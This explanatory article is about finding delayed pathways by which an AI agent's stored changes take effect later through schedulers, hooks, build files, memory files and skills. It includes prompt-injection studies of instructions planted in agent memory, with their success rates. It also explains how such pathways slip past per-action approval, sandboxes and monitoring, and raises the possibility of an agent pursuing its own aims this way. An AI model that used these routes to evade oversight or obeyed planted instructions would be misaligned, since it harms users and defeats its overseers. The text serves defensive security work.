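# Finding hidden pathways through which an AI agent's changes take effect later

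## What does it mean for an agent's action to take effect later?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by using software tools, which let it search a mailbox, edit a file, update a database or start another program. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents from chatbots in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*: "A chatbot produces text; an agent can act." Many of an agent's actions take full effect immediately, and a person can look at the result and judge it. Others have no noticeable effect until hours or weeks later, when a scheduled program, an online service or another agent finds what the first agent left behind and acts on it.

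### Tools, limits and injected instructions

The model only writes text, and a program that engineers call the harness acts on it. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026), a paper about hiding files from coding agents, defines the harness as the program that runs the model and executes its tool calls. To make a tool call, the model writes a request in an agreed format, for example to rename a folder. The harness carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model reads before writing its next request. A long task can take hundreds of these rounds.

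An agent's action space is everything it can do with its tools and permissions. A mail assistant whose account can delete messages has deletion in its action space, even if it has only ever written summaries. An agent's action space is often larger than its task requires. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that coding agents commonly run command-line tools with all the permissions of the person using them.

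One way to reduce the possible pathways is to run the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what its processes can read, write or contact. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent design, calls a sandbox a "controlled execution boundary". In Claude Code, a coding agent, the default sandbox lets commands write only inside the current project folder and contact only approved internet domains. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Sandboxing*, the operating system enforces these limits on every process a command starts. Claude Code separately checks permissions before each tool call.

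Prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it, written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It works because models don't firmly separate instructions from the material they are working on. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in 2025, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model processes the recruiter's request and the candidate's sentence in the same way, as preceding text from which to predict the next word. David C doubts that developers will ever fully fix this problem.

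### A stored change, a trigger and an executor

A delayed pathway is a route by which a change made now produces an effect later. It has three parts. The stored change is the file, record, setting or message that the agent leaves behind. The trigger is the time or event, such as a new version of some code, that causes something to act on the stored change. The executor is the program, service, person or other agent that acts on it, using its own permissions.

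A little notation helps to keep these apart. Let *s* be the state of everything outside the agent, including files, settings, records and queued messages. At time *t* the agent takes an action *a*, which turns *s* into *s′*. At a later time *t′* the trigger fires, and an executor *x* with permissions *P* reads the state and produces an effect *e*:

*s′* = *a*(*s*), at time *t*

*e* = *x*(*s′*, *P*), at time *t′* > *t*

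The effect counts as a consequence of the agent's action only if the executor would have done something different without that action, that is, if *x*(*s′*, *P*) differs from *x*(*s*, *P*). This notation leaves out the changes that other people and programs make to the state between *t* and *t′*. The executor reads *s′* with those changes applied, so an agent may supply part of a pathway and somebody else the rest.

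In one harmless case, an office manager asks an agent to tidy a shared drive, and the agent renames the folder "Invoices" to "Invoices 2026". Two years earlier, a colleague set up a backup job that copies "Invoices" every Sunday night. That Sunday, the job finds no folder of that name and finishes without copying anything. The stored change is the new name, the trigger is the Sunday schedule, the executor is the backup program, and the effect is a missing copy. On Monday someone notices the gap and corrects the setting, and no data are lost. If the disk had failed that night, any invoices added since the previous backup could have been lost.

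In the folder case the executor is an ordinary program, but it can also be the same agent running later, as in *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The agent in that study keeps two files between sessions: a memory file, which the harness loads at the start of every new session, and a list of standing tasks, which a timer makes the agent read and carry out (every thirty minutes, by default). An outsider hides an instruction in an otherwise legitimate email, and the agent copies it into one of the two files. Nothing looks wrong when the session ends. Later the agent reads the file and follows the instruction, typically by sending private data to an outside address.

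They write the chance that such an attack succeeds as the probability that the agent stores the instruction times the probability that it later acts on it, given that it stored it. The first factor covers the step from *s* to *s′*, and the second covers the step from *s′* to *e*. They measured the two separately across 66 delayed-attack tasks and five models, and found that the second step offered little protection. In the timer-driven tasks, Qwen3-235B-A22B stored the instruction in 28 of 30 cases, carried it out in 23 of them at the first later session and was still carrying it out in 21 at the fifth. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored it in only three cases, but acted on it in all three in every one of the five sessions. Three cases are few, and newer models have since surpassed both of these, but the reason for the persistence doesn't depend much on the model. A file stays unchanged on the disk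 until something edits it, so the fifth session starts from practically the same input as the first.

### Why approving each action can miss the effect

Many safeguards judge a tool call when the agent proposes it. *CASEL* (2026), for example, is a method for deciding when an agent should pause before acting. For each proposed call, it estimates *p*, the probability that the call is invalid given the task, the policy, the tool's rules and the state of the environment, and *c*, how bad a wrong call would be. The product *pc* is the expected harm. A controller weighs this against the burden of checking, then runs the call directly, verifies it, tries it in a sandbox, asks the user a question, seeks approval or declines.

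That procedure would let the folder rename go ahead. The manager asked for a tidy drive, the policy allows renaming, and the request is correctly formed. The rename is a bad idea only because of a line in the backup program's settings, which nobody has opened. *CASEL* includes the state of the environment in its definition of an invalid call, but the controller's only information about that state is what the agent has already observed, so *p* comes out low. At time *t* there is no effect to inspect, so a reviewer has to predict one, which requires knowing that the executor exists.

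Checking the result straight after the call is stricter and catches more. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, describe an agent that has approval to mark an invoice as paid. The database makes the update and reports success, but an automatic rule in the database also inserts a notification that nobody approved. Their system compares everything that changed with what the application approved, finds the extra entry and cancels both writes. It can do this because the extra entry appears at once. In the folder case, the same comparison would find only the approved change. Zhang and colleagues also point out that an approval can go stale, for instance when a company blocklists a supplier after someone has approved paying it. A longer delay before an action takes effect gives more time for this to happen.

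A different difficulty arises when the executor has permissions that the agent lacks. In 1988 Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates source code into a runnable form, which had permission to write in a directory of billing files. As SC Media retells it, a user directed the compiler's output there and the compiler overwrote the bills. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority for somebody else's purpose. If *Q* stands for the agent's permissions, the same problem can occur when *e* lies outside *Q* but inside *P*. A reviewer who checks every call against *Q* will find them all permitted, even though the agent ultimately caused something it had no permission to do.

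Sandboxes have this weakness too, since they confine the agent's processes but not every program that later reads the agent's files. Anthropic warns that if a sandbox allows writing in the wrong directories, code can end up running "in different security contexts" when other users or system processes open files there. Blocking writes to those directories helps, but a coding agent has to write somewhere, and Anthropic also cautions that any isolation that leaves the project folder writable still lets the agent alter the code in it. Some programs that read such files run with fewer restrictions than the agent. For example, NVIDIA lists hooks, commands that a coding tool runs automatically on set events, among the functions that often run outside the sandbox. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Pillar Security, a security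 firm, found such routes in four popular coding tools.

The agent may also have stopped running by the time its action takes effect, so halting it can't prevent the effect, and working out what happened is harder. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why an existing monitoring tool fails to connect such effects to the agent. The tool follows the agent's process and the processes it starts, and it links events to the model's output partly by how close together in time they occur. Both methods fail when a system scheduler runs a stored job, because the scheduler isn't descended from the agent's process and may run the job hours or days later. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem among agents, where leftover state can pass to sibling agents and future sessions through shared lists of tools and saved data.

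The later step also looks normal by itself. The backup job runs on Sunday the way it does every week. Xu and colleagues note that an agent reading its memory file performs byte-for-byte the same operation whether it acts on a planted entry or a legitimate one.

Reviewing a change when the agent writes it still has some value. In the same experiments, GPT-5.4 stored the planted instruction in only four of the 66 tasks, so a careful model stopped most of these attacks at the first step. But those entries were orders to do things like send data to a stranger's address, which are obviously suspicious, while a new folder name is not. Reviewing whole sequences of actions instead of single ones helps only in part. Tripathi and colleagues treat security as a property of the path an agent takes and require every step on it to be permissible, which is a higher standard than checking calls one at a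 time. But they check only the agents' own steps, which don't include the Sunday backup.

### Mistakes, outside instructions and an agent's own aims

The folder case was an honest mistake. Such mistakes seem to come more from failing to investigate first than from poor execution. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested ten combinations of model and harness and found that agents could be good at assessing an action on paper but much weaker when they had to investigate and act for themselves. They often investigated too little or acted too early, but usually carried out the action reliably once they had established the facts they needed. The agent that renamed "Invoices" operated the tool correctly but never checked what else used the name.

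The second possible origin is an outsider's instruction. Xu and colleagues assume an attacker who can't directly access the agent's memory or task list. The attacker can only place text in something the agent reads and then leave, and the agent itself stores the instruction. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, makes a related point about memory in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), that an agent can keep acting on a false premise long after its source is gone.

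The remaining possibility is that the agent uses a delayed pathway to pursue an aim of its own, one that its developers and users did not intend, even though nobody has tampered with the model or slipped it an instruction. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency, treats "uncompromised models" that pursue misaligned objectives as a separate category of risk. The category includes specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the literal wording of its goal but defeats its purpose. The request defines this risk but gives no example, so it is much weaker evidence than the experiments on planted instructions.

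The origin matters a great deal when deciding what to repair, because a filter that detects injected text does nothing about a careless rename. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) therefore sorts harms by root cause rather than outward appearance. The origin matters less for finding pathways. The route from the folder's name to the missing backup exists whether an agent stumbles onto it, follows a stranger's instruction or picks it deliberately, and the same *a*, *x* and *e* describe all three cases. The origin does affect which routes deserve attention. Accidents will mostly involve common routes, but someone searching for a way through can choose one too unlikely to ever be hit by accident, which is a reason not to discard improbable routes.

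A backdoor is a behaviour that somebody has trained into a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, and that stays dormant until a particular input, also called a "trigger", appears. Backdoors differ from delayed pathways, and NIST also lists them separately. Replacing the model removes a backdoor because the dormant behaviour is stored in the model. A delayed pathway depends on a change stored in a folder, a schedule or a database, which remains after the operator has replaced the model or switched the agent off. If a backdoored model leaves such a change behind, the backdoor explains why the agent wrote it, and the pathway explains how it later took effect.

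Anyone responsible for an agent would want to find such pathways before a change takes effect through them. How can they do that when each part may be working as its designer intended? Would it help to use sneak circuit analysis, which engineers developed to find unintended paths in spacecraft wiring when no component had failed?

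## Where do dormant triggers sit in an agent's environment?

Administrators and programmers set up most of the triggers that an agent can reach, so that backups, tests and updates would run automatically. An ordinary work computer has dozens of these triggers before anyone installs an agent on it.

An agent can create a new trigger, for example by adding a job to a schedule. It can also change something that an existing job will read, as happened with the "Invoices" folder. New triggers are easier to look for because they usually go in a few known places, while a change to something a job reads could be almost anywhere.

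### Clocks and events

On Linux and similar systems, the traditional scheduler is a program called cron. A file called a crontab lists the programs to run and when to run them, according to *Scheduled Task/Job* (2019), an entry in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques run by the research non-profit MITRE. Cron checks the schedule every minute and starts whatever is due. Newer Linux systems also have system timers, which start programs on a schedule too but can catch up on a run missed while the machine was off. Windows has Task Scheduler, and Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, has a scheduler of its own.

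A user's crontab jobs run with that user's permissions. Ordinary users can usually edit their own crontabs, so an agent working under a user's account often can too. A scheduled task can also run under a specified account, including one with elevated privileges, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1053 Scheduled Task/Job Mappings*, which is based on an older version of ATT&CK. An administrator's nightly job can therefore become a confused deputy if it reads a file that the agent can edit.

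Other triggers depend on an event instead of a set time. A webhook is a message that one service sends automatically to another when a chosen event occurs, such as a new payment. Somebody registers the receiving address in the first service's settings, and the program at that address acts on each message. The registration isn't on the agent's computer, so searching the files there won't find it.

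Git, the program that most software teams use to record versions of their code, can run scripts called hooks at set moments, such as just before it records a new version. A hook runs with the permissions of whoever is using Git. By default, Git keeps hooks in a local folder that it doesn't copy when someone shares the project, so colleagues reviewing the shared code won't see them.

Continuous integration (CI) services automatically build, test and often release software when its code changes. A workflow file in the project lists the events that start the process and the steps to run. The CI service runs those steps on its own machines, sometimes with credentials for publishing the software. An agent that can only edit project files may therefore cause a release that it had no permission to make itself.

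In a database, a trigger is a rule that runs when someone adds, changes or deletes a record. One such trigger inserted the unapproved notification in the earlier invoice example. Depending on the database product and its settings, a trigger runs with the permissions of either the person changing the record or the trigger's owner. A file watcher is a program that reacts to changes in a folder, for instance by importing every document saved there.

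An agent can encounter event triggers even without access to a command line. MITRE's *Event Triggered Execution* (2020) includes cloud services and office software, where an automatic workflow might start when someone uploads a file or an email matches a rule. An AI office assistant with permission to edit such rules can create a delayed pathway using only a settings page.

The delay before an event trigger fires has no upper limit. For example, a database rule that runs when someone closes a customer account has no effect until that happens. A reviewer who monitors the system for a night or a week after an agent's change could easily miss the effect.

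### Files that take effect when a program loads them

A shell is the program that runs typed commands. When it starts, it runs any commands in a start-up file, such as the user's profile. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the tool descriptions that Claude Code supplies to its model. According to the shell tool's description, variables don't carry over from one command to the next, but each shell is set up from the user's profile. A line that the agent adds to the profile can therefore take effect in later shells, including ones that the user opens long after the agent has finished.

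Some code editors can run a task stored with a project, such as starting a test server, when a person opens the project folder, usually after asking whether they trust the folder. Package managers, which download ready-made code for a project, can also run scripts that come with that code. An agent that adds a package to the project's list only edits text, and the package's script may run days later, when a colleague or the CI service next installs everything on the list.

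Build files can also hold dormant triggers. A build file contains the instructions a build tool follows to turn source code into a finished program. Much of it looks like settings, such as names, folder paths and options, but it can also contain commands, which the build tool runs. Anyone who can edit the file can therefore control what the next build does, on the machine and with the permissions of whoever starts it.

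*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* explains why this defeats a common kind of permission check. In the paper, a coding agent works on a fluid-flow simulation program, and the compiler has to read some confidential files that the agent may not see. The harness blocks the agent from opening them directly, but it has to allow the build command, and a recipe run by that command could print a confidential file. The permission rules compare the text of a command with a list, and the text is the same whatever the recipe contains. The paper therefore includes build files among the things that have to be trusted, on the condition that the agent can't edit the recipe. Its author reasoned this route out and didn't test it, but it follows directly from what build tools do. MITRE's entry on event triggers also describes malware that altered a project's build settings so that its code would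 run during the next build.

A file's name or appearance is a poor guide to whether it can cause anything to run. Even a plain text file can do this if a program carries out the instructions in it, so a reviewer has to know which programs read the file.

### Systems that restore a stored configuration

In a reconciling system, an administrator writes a configuration that describes how things should be, and a program called a controller repeatedly compares it with reality and corrects any difference. In Kubernetes, for example, a configuration might specify three copies of a web server. If one crashes, a controller starts another. Many companies manage their servers and cloud accounts similarly and keep the configuration in a Git repository, where an agent may be able to edit it.

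The controller usually needs broad permissions because it has to create and remove things throughout the system. Deleting a line from the configuration can matter as much as adding one, since some controllers remove whatever the configuration no longer mentions. Repairs made by hand often don't last. If an engineer stops an unwanted program, the controller restarts it because the configuration still lists it.

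The same process can undo an agent's work. Suppose an agent gives a failing program more memory by changing the running system directly, correctly observes that the program has recovered, and reports success. At the next comparison a few minutes later, the controller restores the old memory limit from a stored change that someone else wrote earlier, and the program fails again.

### Instructions, memory and skills

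Agents have added a kind of trigger in which the stored change can be ordinary prose that a language model later carries out. *Bad Memory* (2026), a study of attacks through agents' memory, lists some of the files involved: CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, AGENTS.md for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and SOUL.md for the personal assistant OpenClaw. The harness loads these files at the start of a session and the agent can update them, as with the memory file that Xu and colleagues tested. In that test, the file's text went into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before anything the user asks.

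Letting an agent update its memory files can be useful. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports that coding agents left to run by themselves for tens of hours became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. Restarting the session every hour helped. Five minutes before each restart, a program prompted the agent to update its memory files, and the new session continued from them.

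*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, found five agents that carried nothing over from one task to the next, including SWE-agent and OpenHands. In another, Cline, the model writes lasting instructions that the harness loads into later sessions. Several of the agents without a memory still load user-written project instructions, and an agent could change these for later sessions if it can write to the folder where they are stored. An auditor should therefore check what the harness loads as well as what its developers call memory.

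A stored memory can also have its own trigger. *Who Schedules Agent Memory?* (2026) describes a system in which one mode attaches a memory entry to a short program, written by a language model, that checks for a condition. When the condition holds, the system gives the entry to the main agent without being asked, so the agent doesn't have to stop to search its memory. An entry may therefore have no influence until a particular situation arises, and a reviewer has to read both the entry and its condition to know when that will be.

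Some designs make old memories count for less. Brady (2026), in *Springdrift*, describes a system for running an agent continuously over weeks or months. It gives each stored fact a confidence *c*₀, and when the agent looks the fact up *t* days later, the system calculates

*c*ₜ = *c*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the half-life, 30 days by default. A fact stored with a confidence of 0.8 therefore has 0.4 after a month and 0.2 after two. This helps against facts that have gone out of date, but it gives little protection over short delays. After a week, the same fact still has about 85% of its original confidence.

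Skills are another kind of stored instruction. According to the tool description that Park and colleagues reproduced, a skill is a packaged set of instructions for a particular kind of task, such as releasing software. The model sees a list of one-line descriptions and loads the full instructions when a task matches one. A skill for preparing tax returns might therefore stay unused for most of the year. Skills can include scripts as well as prose, according to PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces MITRE's material on attacks against AI.

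Several agents can share a skill, so one edit may affect all of them. A skill can also change after review, so checking the original version doesn't establish that later versions are safe. OpenClaw's threat model therefore lists installing a malicious skill and later corrupting a skill's updates as separate threats.

### Jobs that agents schedule for themselves

An agent with a scheduling tool can arrange its own next run. In Claude Code, the simplest scheduled jobs belong to a session. According to Anthropic's documentation, a session can hold up to 50 jobs, which run only while the program is open and idle. Recurring jobs run one last time after seven days and then expire. If the user doesn't choose an interval, the model picks a delay between one minute and one hour and displays its reason. The user can ask for a list of jobs and cancel any of them.

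Claude Code's cloud tasks can last much longer and keep working when the user's laptop is closed. A cloud task can start at a set time, when another program requests it, or after an event on GitHub, a website where teams store code. According to Anthropic, anything the task does through the user's linked accounts appears as the user's own action. A colleague who receives a message from such a task may not be able to tell that an agent wrote it.

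According to the documentation, the model treats the instructions saved with a cloud task as its assignment when the task starts, but they can't count as approval for particular actions. The trigger shows only that an authorised session stored the instructions earlier. A person may have asked for the task, but there may be nobody present to approve what it does when it runs. In the list of past runs, "succeeded" means only that the session ended without a reported failure, so the agent may not have finished the work.

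Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReLiveGym*, tested how much an agent's control over its own timing affects its work. They gave eight language models tasks lasting simulated weeks, using replayed news, market data and social media posts. The tasks included alerting a user before a market price moved and entering company filings in a web application. The researchers compared three ways for an agent to decide when to act again:

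- With the sleep tool, the agent chooses a length of time and continues when it has passed.
- With the watcher, the agent writes a program that monitors the data and returns control to the model when a condition holds.
- With scheduled jobs, the agent can list, create, change and delete its own one-time and recurring triggers, and can attach a note about the purpose of each.

In the version with scheduled jobs, the researchers also set a baseline schedule that the agent could read but not change. For example, this schedule started the agent at least every six hours in the market-alert task and once a day in a task that required a daily digest. The agent could also schedule additional runs.

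All three methods let an agent resume when it chooses, but some are easier to inspect than others. A scheduled job has an entry that a person can read, though the agent writes the note itself and may leave it out. The watcher's trigger is a condition inside a program, so a person has to understand the code to know when it will fire. An agent using the sleep tool has only one pending wake time, stored in the process running the agent.

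Whether agents used a sleep tool or scheduled jobs made a considerable difference. In the two tasks that required a web browser, agents using the sleep tool sometimes skipped whole days without doing meaningful work, and scheduled jobs did better. In a forecasting task, scheduled jobs did worse because agents woke more often and kept pushing their predictions towards certainty. In every task, results varied more between repeated runs of the same set-up than between timing methods, so they don't establish one best design. They still give developers a reason to let agents schedule work, at least for some tasks.

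In Springdrift, an agent can create reminders, appointments, to-do items and recurring tasks, each of which sends a message to the agent's main program when it is due. By default, Brady limits the agent to 20 autonomous cycles and 500,000 tokens an hour. A cycle is one pass from an incoming message to a finished response, and tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. When the agent reaches either limit, the scheduler skips jobs until the hourly window moves on.

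These limits still allow 480 cycles and 12 million tokens a day. They can stop a runaway loop or prevent an unexpectedly large bill, but a harmful job that runs once a month would stay far below them. A burst of trivial jobs could also use up the allowance and delay an important one.

Springdrift's displays are more useful for finding individual jobs. The operator can see the scheduler in a web dashboard, and the model receives a status summary every cycle that includes pending and overdue jobs. Messages from the scheduler also go through stricter safety checks than messages the operator types, because nobody may be there to read the response. Brady's evidence comes from one installation with one operator over 23 days, so it shows that such a design can work but not how often it would catch a harmful job.

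The families differ in whose permissions apply and in where a person would have to look:

| Family | Who can write the stored change | What fires it | Whose permissions apply | Typical delay | Where a person could see it waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock-driven: cron, system timers | Users for their own jobs, administrators for system jobs | A set time or interval | The job's account, sometimes an administrator's | Minutes to months | Crontabs, timer lists, Windows Task Scheduler |
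| Event-driven: webhooks, Git hooks, CI workflows, database triggers, file watchers | Anyone who can edit the project, database rules or service settings | A code change, upload, changed record or other chosen event | The person causing the event, the receiving service or the rule's owner | Seconds to years | Workflow files, the local hooks folder, database rules, service settings |
| Load-driven: shell start-up files, editor tasks, install scripts, build files | Anyone who can edit the user's or project's files | Opening a shell or project, installing packages, building | Whoever opens, installs or builds | Minutes to months | The files themselves, including the scripts inside packages |
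| Reconciling systems | Anyone who can change the stored configuration | A difference between the configuration and reality | The controller's, often broad | Seconds to an hour | The configuration and the controller's list of differences |
| Instruction files and memory | The user, the agent and anyone else who can edit them | A new session, a timer or a matching condition | The later session's | Minutes to months | Text files, memory databases |
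| Shared skills | The skill's author, and anyone who can edit or update it | A task that matches its description | The agent that loads it | Hours to months | Skill folders and update histories |
| Self-scheduled jobs | The agent, or a user through the agent | A time, interval or event | The agent's account or the user's linked accounts | A minute to months | The harness's task list or dashboard |

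### Why removing the triggers isn't practical

Removing every trigger would close these pathways, but it would also stop useful work that depends on triggers, such as backups, security updates and software tests. MITRE's *Boot or Logon Autostart Execution*, which covers programs that start automatically when a computer boots or a user logs in, says that preventive controls can't easily stop this kind of attack because it abuses ordinary features of the system.

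Much of a personal agent's usefulness depends on triggers. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) gives the example of a scheduler that regularly starts an assistant to check for urgent emails. Without the scheduler, the user would have to ask for each check, and an urgent email might go unanswered for hours before they did.

An organisation can still remove triggers it doesn't need or restrict who may create new ones. It might allow only administrators to schedule jobs, for instance, and Claude Code has a setting that turns off scheduling within sessions. But an agent that can run programs may be able to delay an action another way, as the sleep tool and watcher in ReLiveGym illustrate. MITRE's *Scheduled Job Analysis* also cautions that people can schedule jobs in "many different and sometimes creative ways", so a list of the well-known schedulers will probably be incomplete. Separately,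 an organisation can restrict changes to the files that triggers read, though this has its own drawbacks.

### What security teams already classify

Security teams have catalogued part of this list for years. The October 2026 version of MITRE's ATT&CK contains 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for business systems, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Its Scheduled Task/Job category includes cron, system timers, Windows tasks and scheduled jobs on systems like Kubernetes. Event Triggered Execution covers many of the event-driven mechanisms, and Poisoned Pipeline Execution covers tampering in CI.

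MITRE's *Scheduled Job Creation* (2021) lists the logs in which a new job may appear on Windows, Linux, macOS and Kubernetes. A company that already monitors those logs could notice when an agent adds a job, without buying or building anything new.

MITRE has extended the same approach to agents in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers instructions added to an agent's memory to change its behaviour persistently, and *Modify AI Agent Configuration* covers altered system prompts, knowledge sources and tool settings. The additions listed in MITRE's *Updates* (2025) include an attacker discovering an agent's "activation triggers", so MITRE already regards the events that start an agent as worth protecting.

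But both catalogues describe what attackers do, and an accident may not resemble an attack. MITRE's *Cross-Platform Detection of Cron Job Abuse for Persistence and Execution* (2025) recommends looking for a suspicious change to a crontab followed by an uncommon program running on a schedule. The "Invoices" case involved neither. To find that pathway, someone would have to list the existing jobs and trace which files, folders and settings each one reads. The catalogues can help with the list, but what the jobs read differs between organisations.

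## What harm have delayed pathways done so far?

Delayed pathways caused expensive failures long before companies used AI agents. A regulator's investigation and two companies' accounts of their own outages describe three of these failures in detail. The evidence about agents is newer and comes mostly from experiments.

### Three failures without an AI agent

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares. On 1 August 2012, its computers sent millions of orders by mistake, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, traced the causes back nine years in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

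Knight used a program called a router to split large customer orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, counted the shares traded so far and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function to another part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg had no way to stop, but the fault did no harm for seven years because nothing called Power Peg.

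In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting sent with an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When the programme started, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept trading after it had filled the customers' orders. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes.

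Before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once the losses began, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made matters worse, because the old code was still on those servers too and the flagged orders now activated it. Undoing the latest change is nonetheless a sensible first response to most faults. The SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the event. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had settled the case for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings.

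The second failure happened at Google Cloud, which rents computing services to other companies. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Ventrata, one of those customers, reproduces Google's incident report in full. On 29 May 2025, Google added code to the program that checks whether each request to its services is allowed. The new code would crash if it read a policy with blank fields. Google released it one region at a time, which normally exposes a fault while it affects few customers. But the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, and none arrived during the release.

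On 12 June a policy with blank fields entered Google's databases, which copied it around the world within seconds. The checking program crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again. Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes, and within 40 they had turned off the faulty check with an emergency switch included in the new code. One large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because so many programs restarting at once overloaded a database, and some Google products took longer. Google's report gives no total for the damage. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) reports that GitLab, a Google customer that hosts software projects, had outages or severe slowdowns in several services for nearly three hours.

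Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites. On 18 November 2025, its engineers changed the permissions on a database to control access more precisely (Cloudflare, 2025). Every five minutes, an automatic query on that database produced a file that helps tell bots from people, and Cloudflare sent the file to all its machines. The people who wrote the query had assumed that it would return results from only one set of tables. Under the new permissions, it also returned results from a second set, so the file listed many items twice. The programs that handle web traffic normally used about 60 items and accepted at most 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the programs failed.

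At first the change had reached only part of the database, so some files were good and some were bad. The network recovered and failed again every few minutes, which made the engineers suspect an attack. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019. Customers on an older version of the software saw no errors, but every visitor to their sites received a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots turned away real people.

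| Failure | Stored change | Trigger | Executor | Delay | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Old trading code, altered in 2005 and left on a server | An order with the reused flag | The router on that server, which could trade for the firm | Seven years from the alteration, at most five days from the faulty installation | More than $460 million |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Code that crashed on blank fields | The arrival of a policy with blank fields | The checking program in every region | 14 days | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes until the checking program recovered everywhere, longer for some products, no sum published |
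| Cloudflare, November 2025 | A new database permission | A five-minute timer | The query, then the traffic programs that loaded its file | 15 to 23 minutes | About three hours of major disruption and nearly six to full recovery, no sum published |

Each of these failures needed at least two ingredients that were harmless on their own. Google's code ran for two weeks without trouble, and the earlier version of the program would presumably have tolerated the blank policy. Cloudflare's permission improved security, and the query worked as long as its authors' assumption held. As with the renamed "Invoices" folder, a reviewer would have needed to know about both ingredients to foresee the failure. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026), a commentary on releasing software, argues that this is typical, since configuration, data and automation set off the worst outages of the preceding year,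 although the defects were in code.

According to the published accounts, no AI agent took part in any of this. But copying code to servers, entering a policy and granting a database permission are ordinary tasks that a company might give an agent.

### What experiments on agents have measured

Xu and colleagues tested instructions planted in an agent's memory file and task list. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, with seven models and 1,896 test cases. In a typical case, an agent working on a user's request reads something an attacker has planted, but finishes the request without doing the harm the attacker wants. The user then makes a second, innocent request, and the researchers check whether the harm happens this time. A language model simulated the results of the agent's tools, so no real payments or deletions took place.

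The planted material was an instruction to carry out later, an instruction that first required the agent to ask the user for missing information, or a false fact that the agent might rely on in a later task. The agent could retain this material in its conversation history, a memory store or a reusable skill. For comparison, each case also had a version in which the harm had to happen during the first request. Fixed rules determined whether an attack had succeeded, for example by checking whether private data had gone to the attacker's address. An independent audit of 100 cases found 97% agreement on these decisions.

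Averaged over the seven models, the attacks succeeded in the following percentages of cases:

| Planted material | Harm during the first request | Later, from conversation history | Later, from memory | Later, from a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction | 8.8 | 27.0 | 32.4 | 39.2 |
| An instruction that needs more information | 0.5 | 25.7 | 31.5 | 39.0 |
| A false fact | 14.1 | 68.9 | 40.7 | 58.8 |

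Delayed attacks worked much more often than immediate ones, and a model's resistance to immediate attacks was a poor guide to its resistance to delayed ones. GPT-5.4 carried out the planted instruction in 3.7% of immediate attacks, but in about 35% of attacks that placed it in a memory or a skill. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate rose from 6.2% in immediate attacks to 92.6% in attacks through skills. A developer who tested only immediate attacks could easily conclude that either model was fairly safe.

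False facts probably worked best because the agent only has to do what the user asks with a wrong detail, rather than accept a suspicious order. In one case, a shop owner asked the agent to remove a discontinued product, and it deleted whatever matched a product number in its history that the attacker had supplied. When the attack came within a single request, the same model asked for confirmation before deleting anything. This result bears most on accidents, since a wrong number that an agent saved by mistake could presumably do the same damage.

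An attack that failed the first time often remained dangerous. When instructions targeted memory, the agents wrote to memory in 84% of cases, but harm followed in only 32%. Li and colleagues took cases in which the agent had stored something but done no harm, and made another innocent request in a new session. For Qwen3.5-Plus, this raised the total success rate among stored instructions from 41% to 86%. Adding more requests between the planting and the trigger, up to 20 interactions in all, reduced the success rate of false facts in conversation history from 63% to 41%. In skills, the rate fell only from 69% to 63%.

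Users might not notice anything wrong, because the agents usually also did the work they were asked to do. Six of the seven models completed all the user's own requests in more than 60% of cases. The best of the three defences in the study, which checked both incoming text and proposed changes to memories and skills, cut the attacks' success rate on four models from 31.8% to 16.4%.

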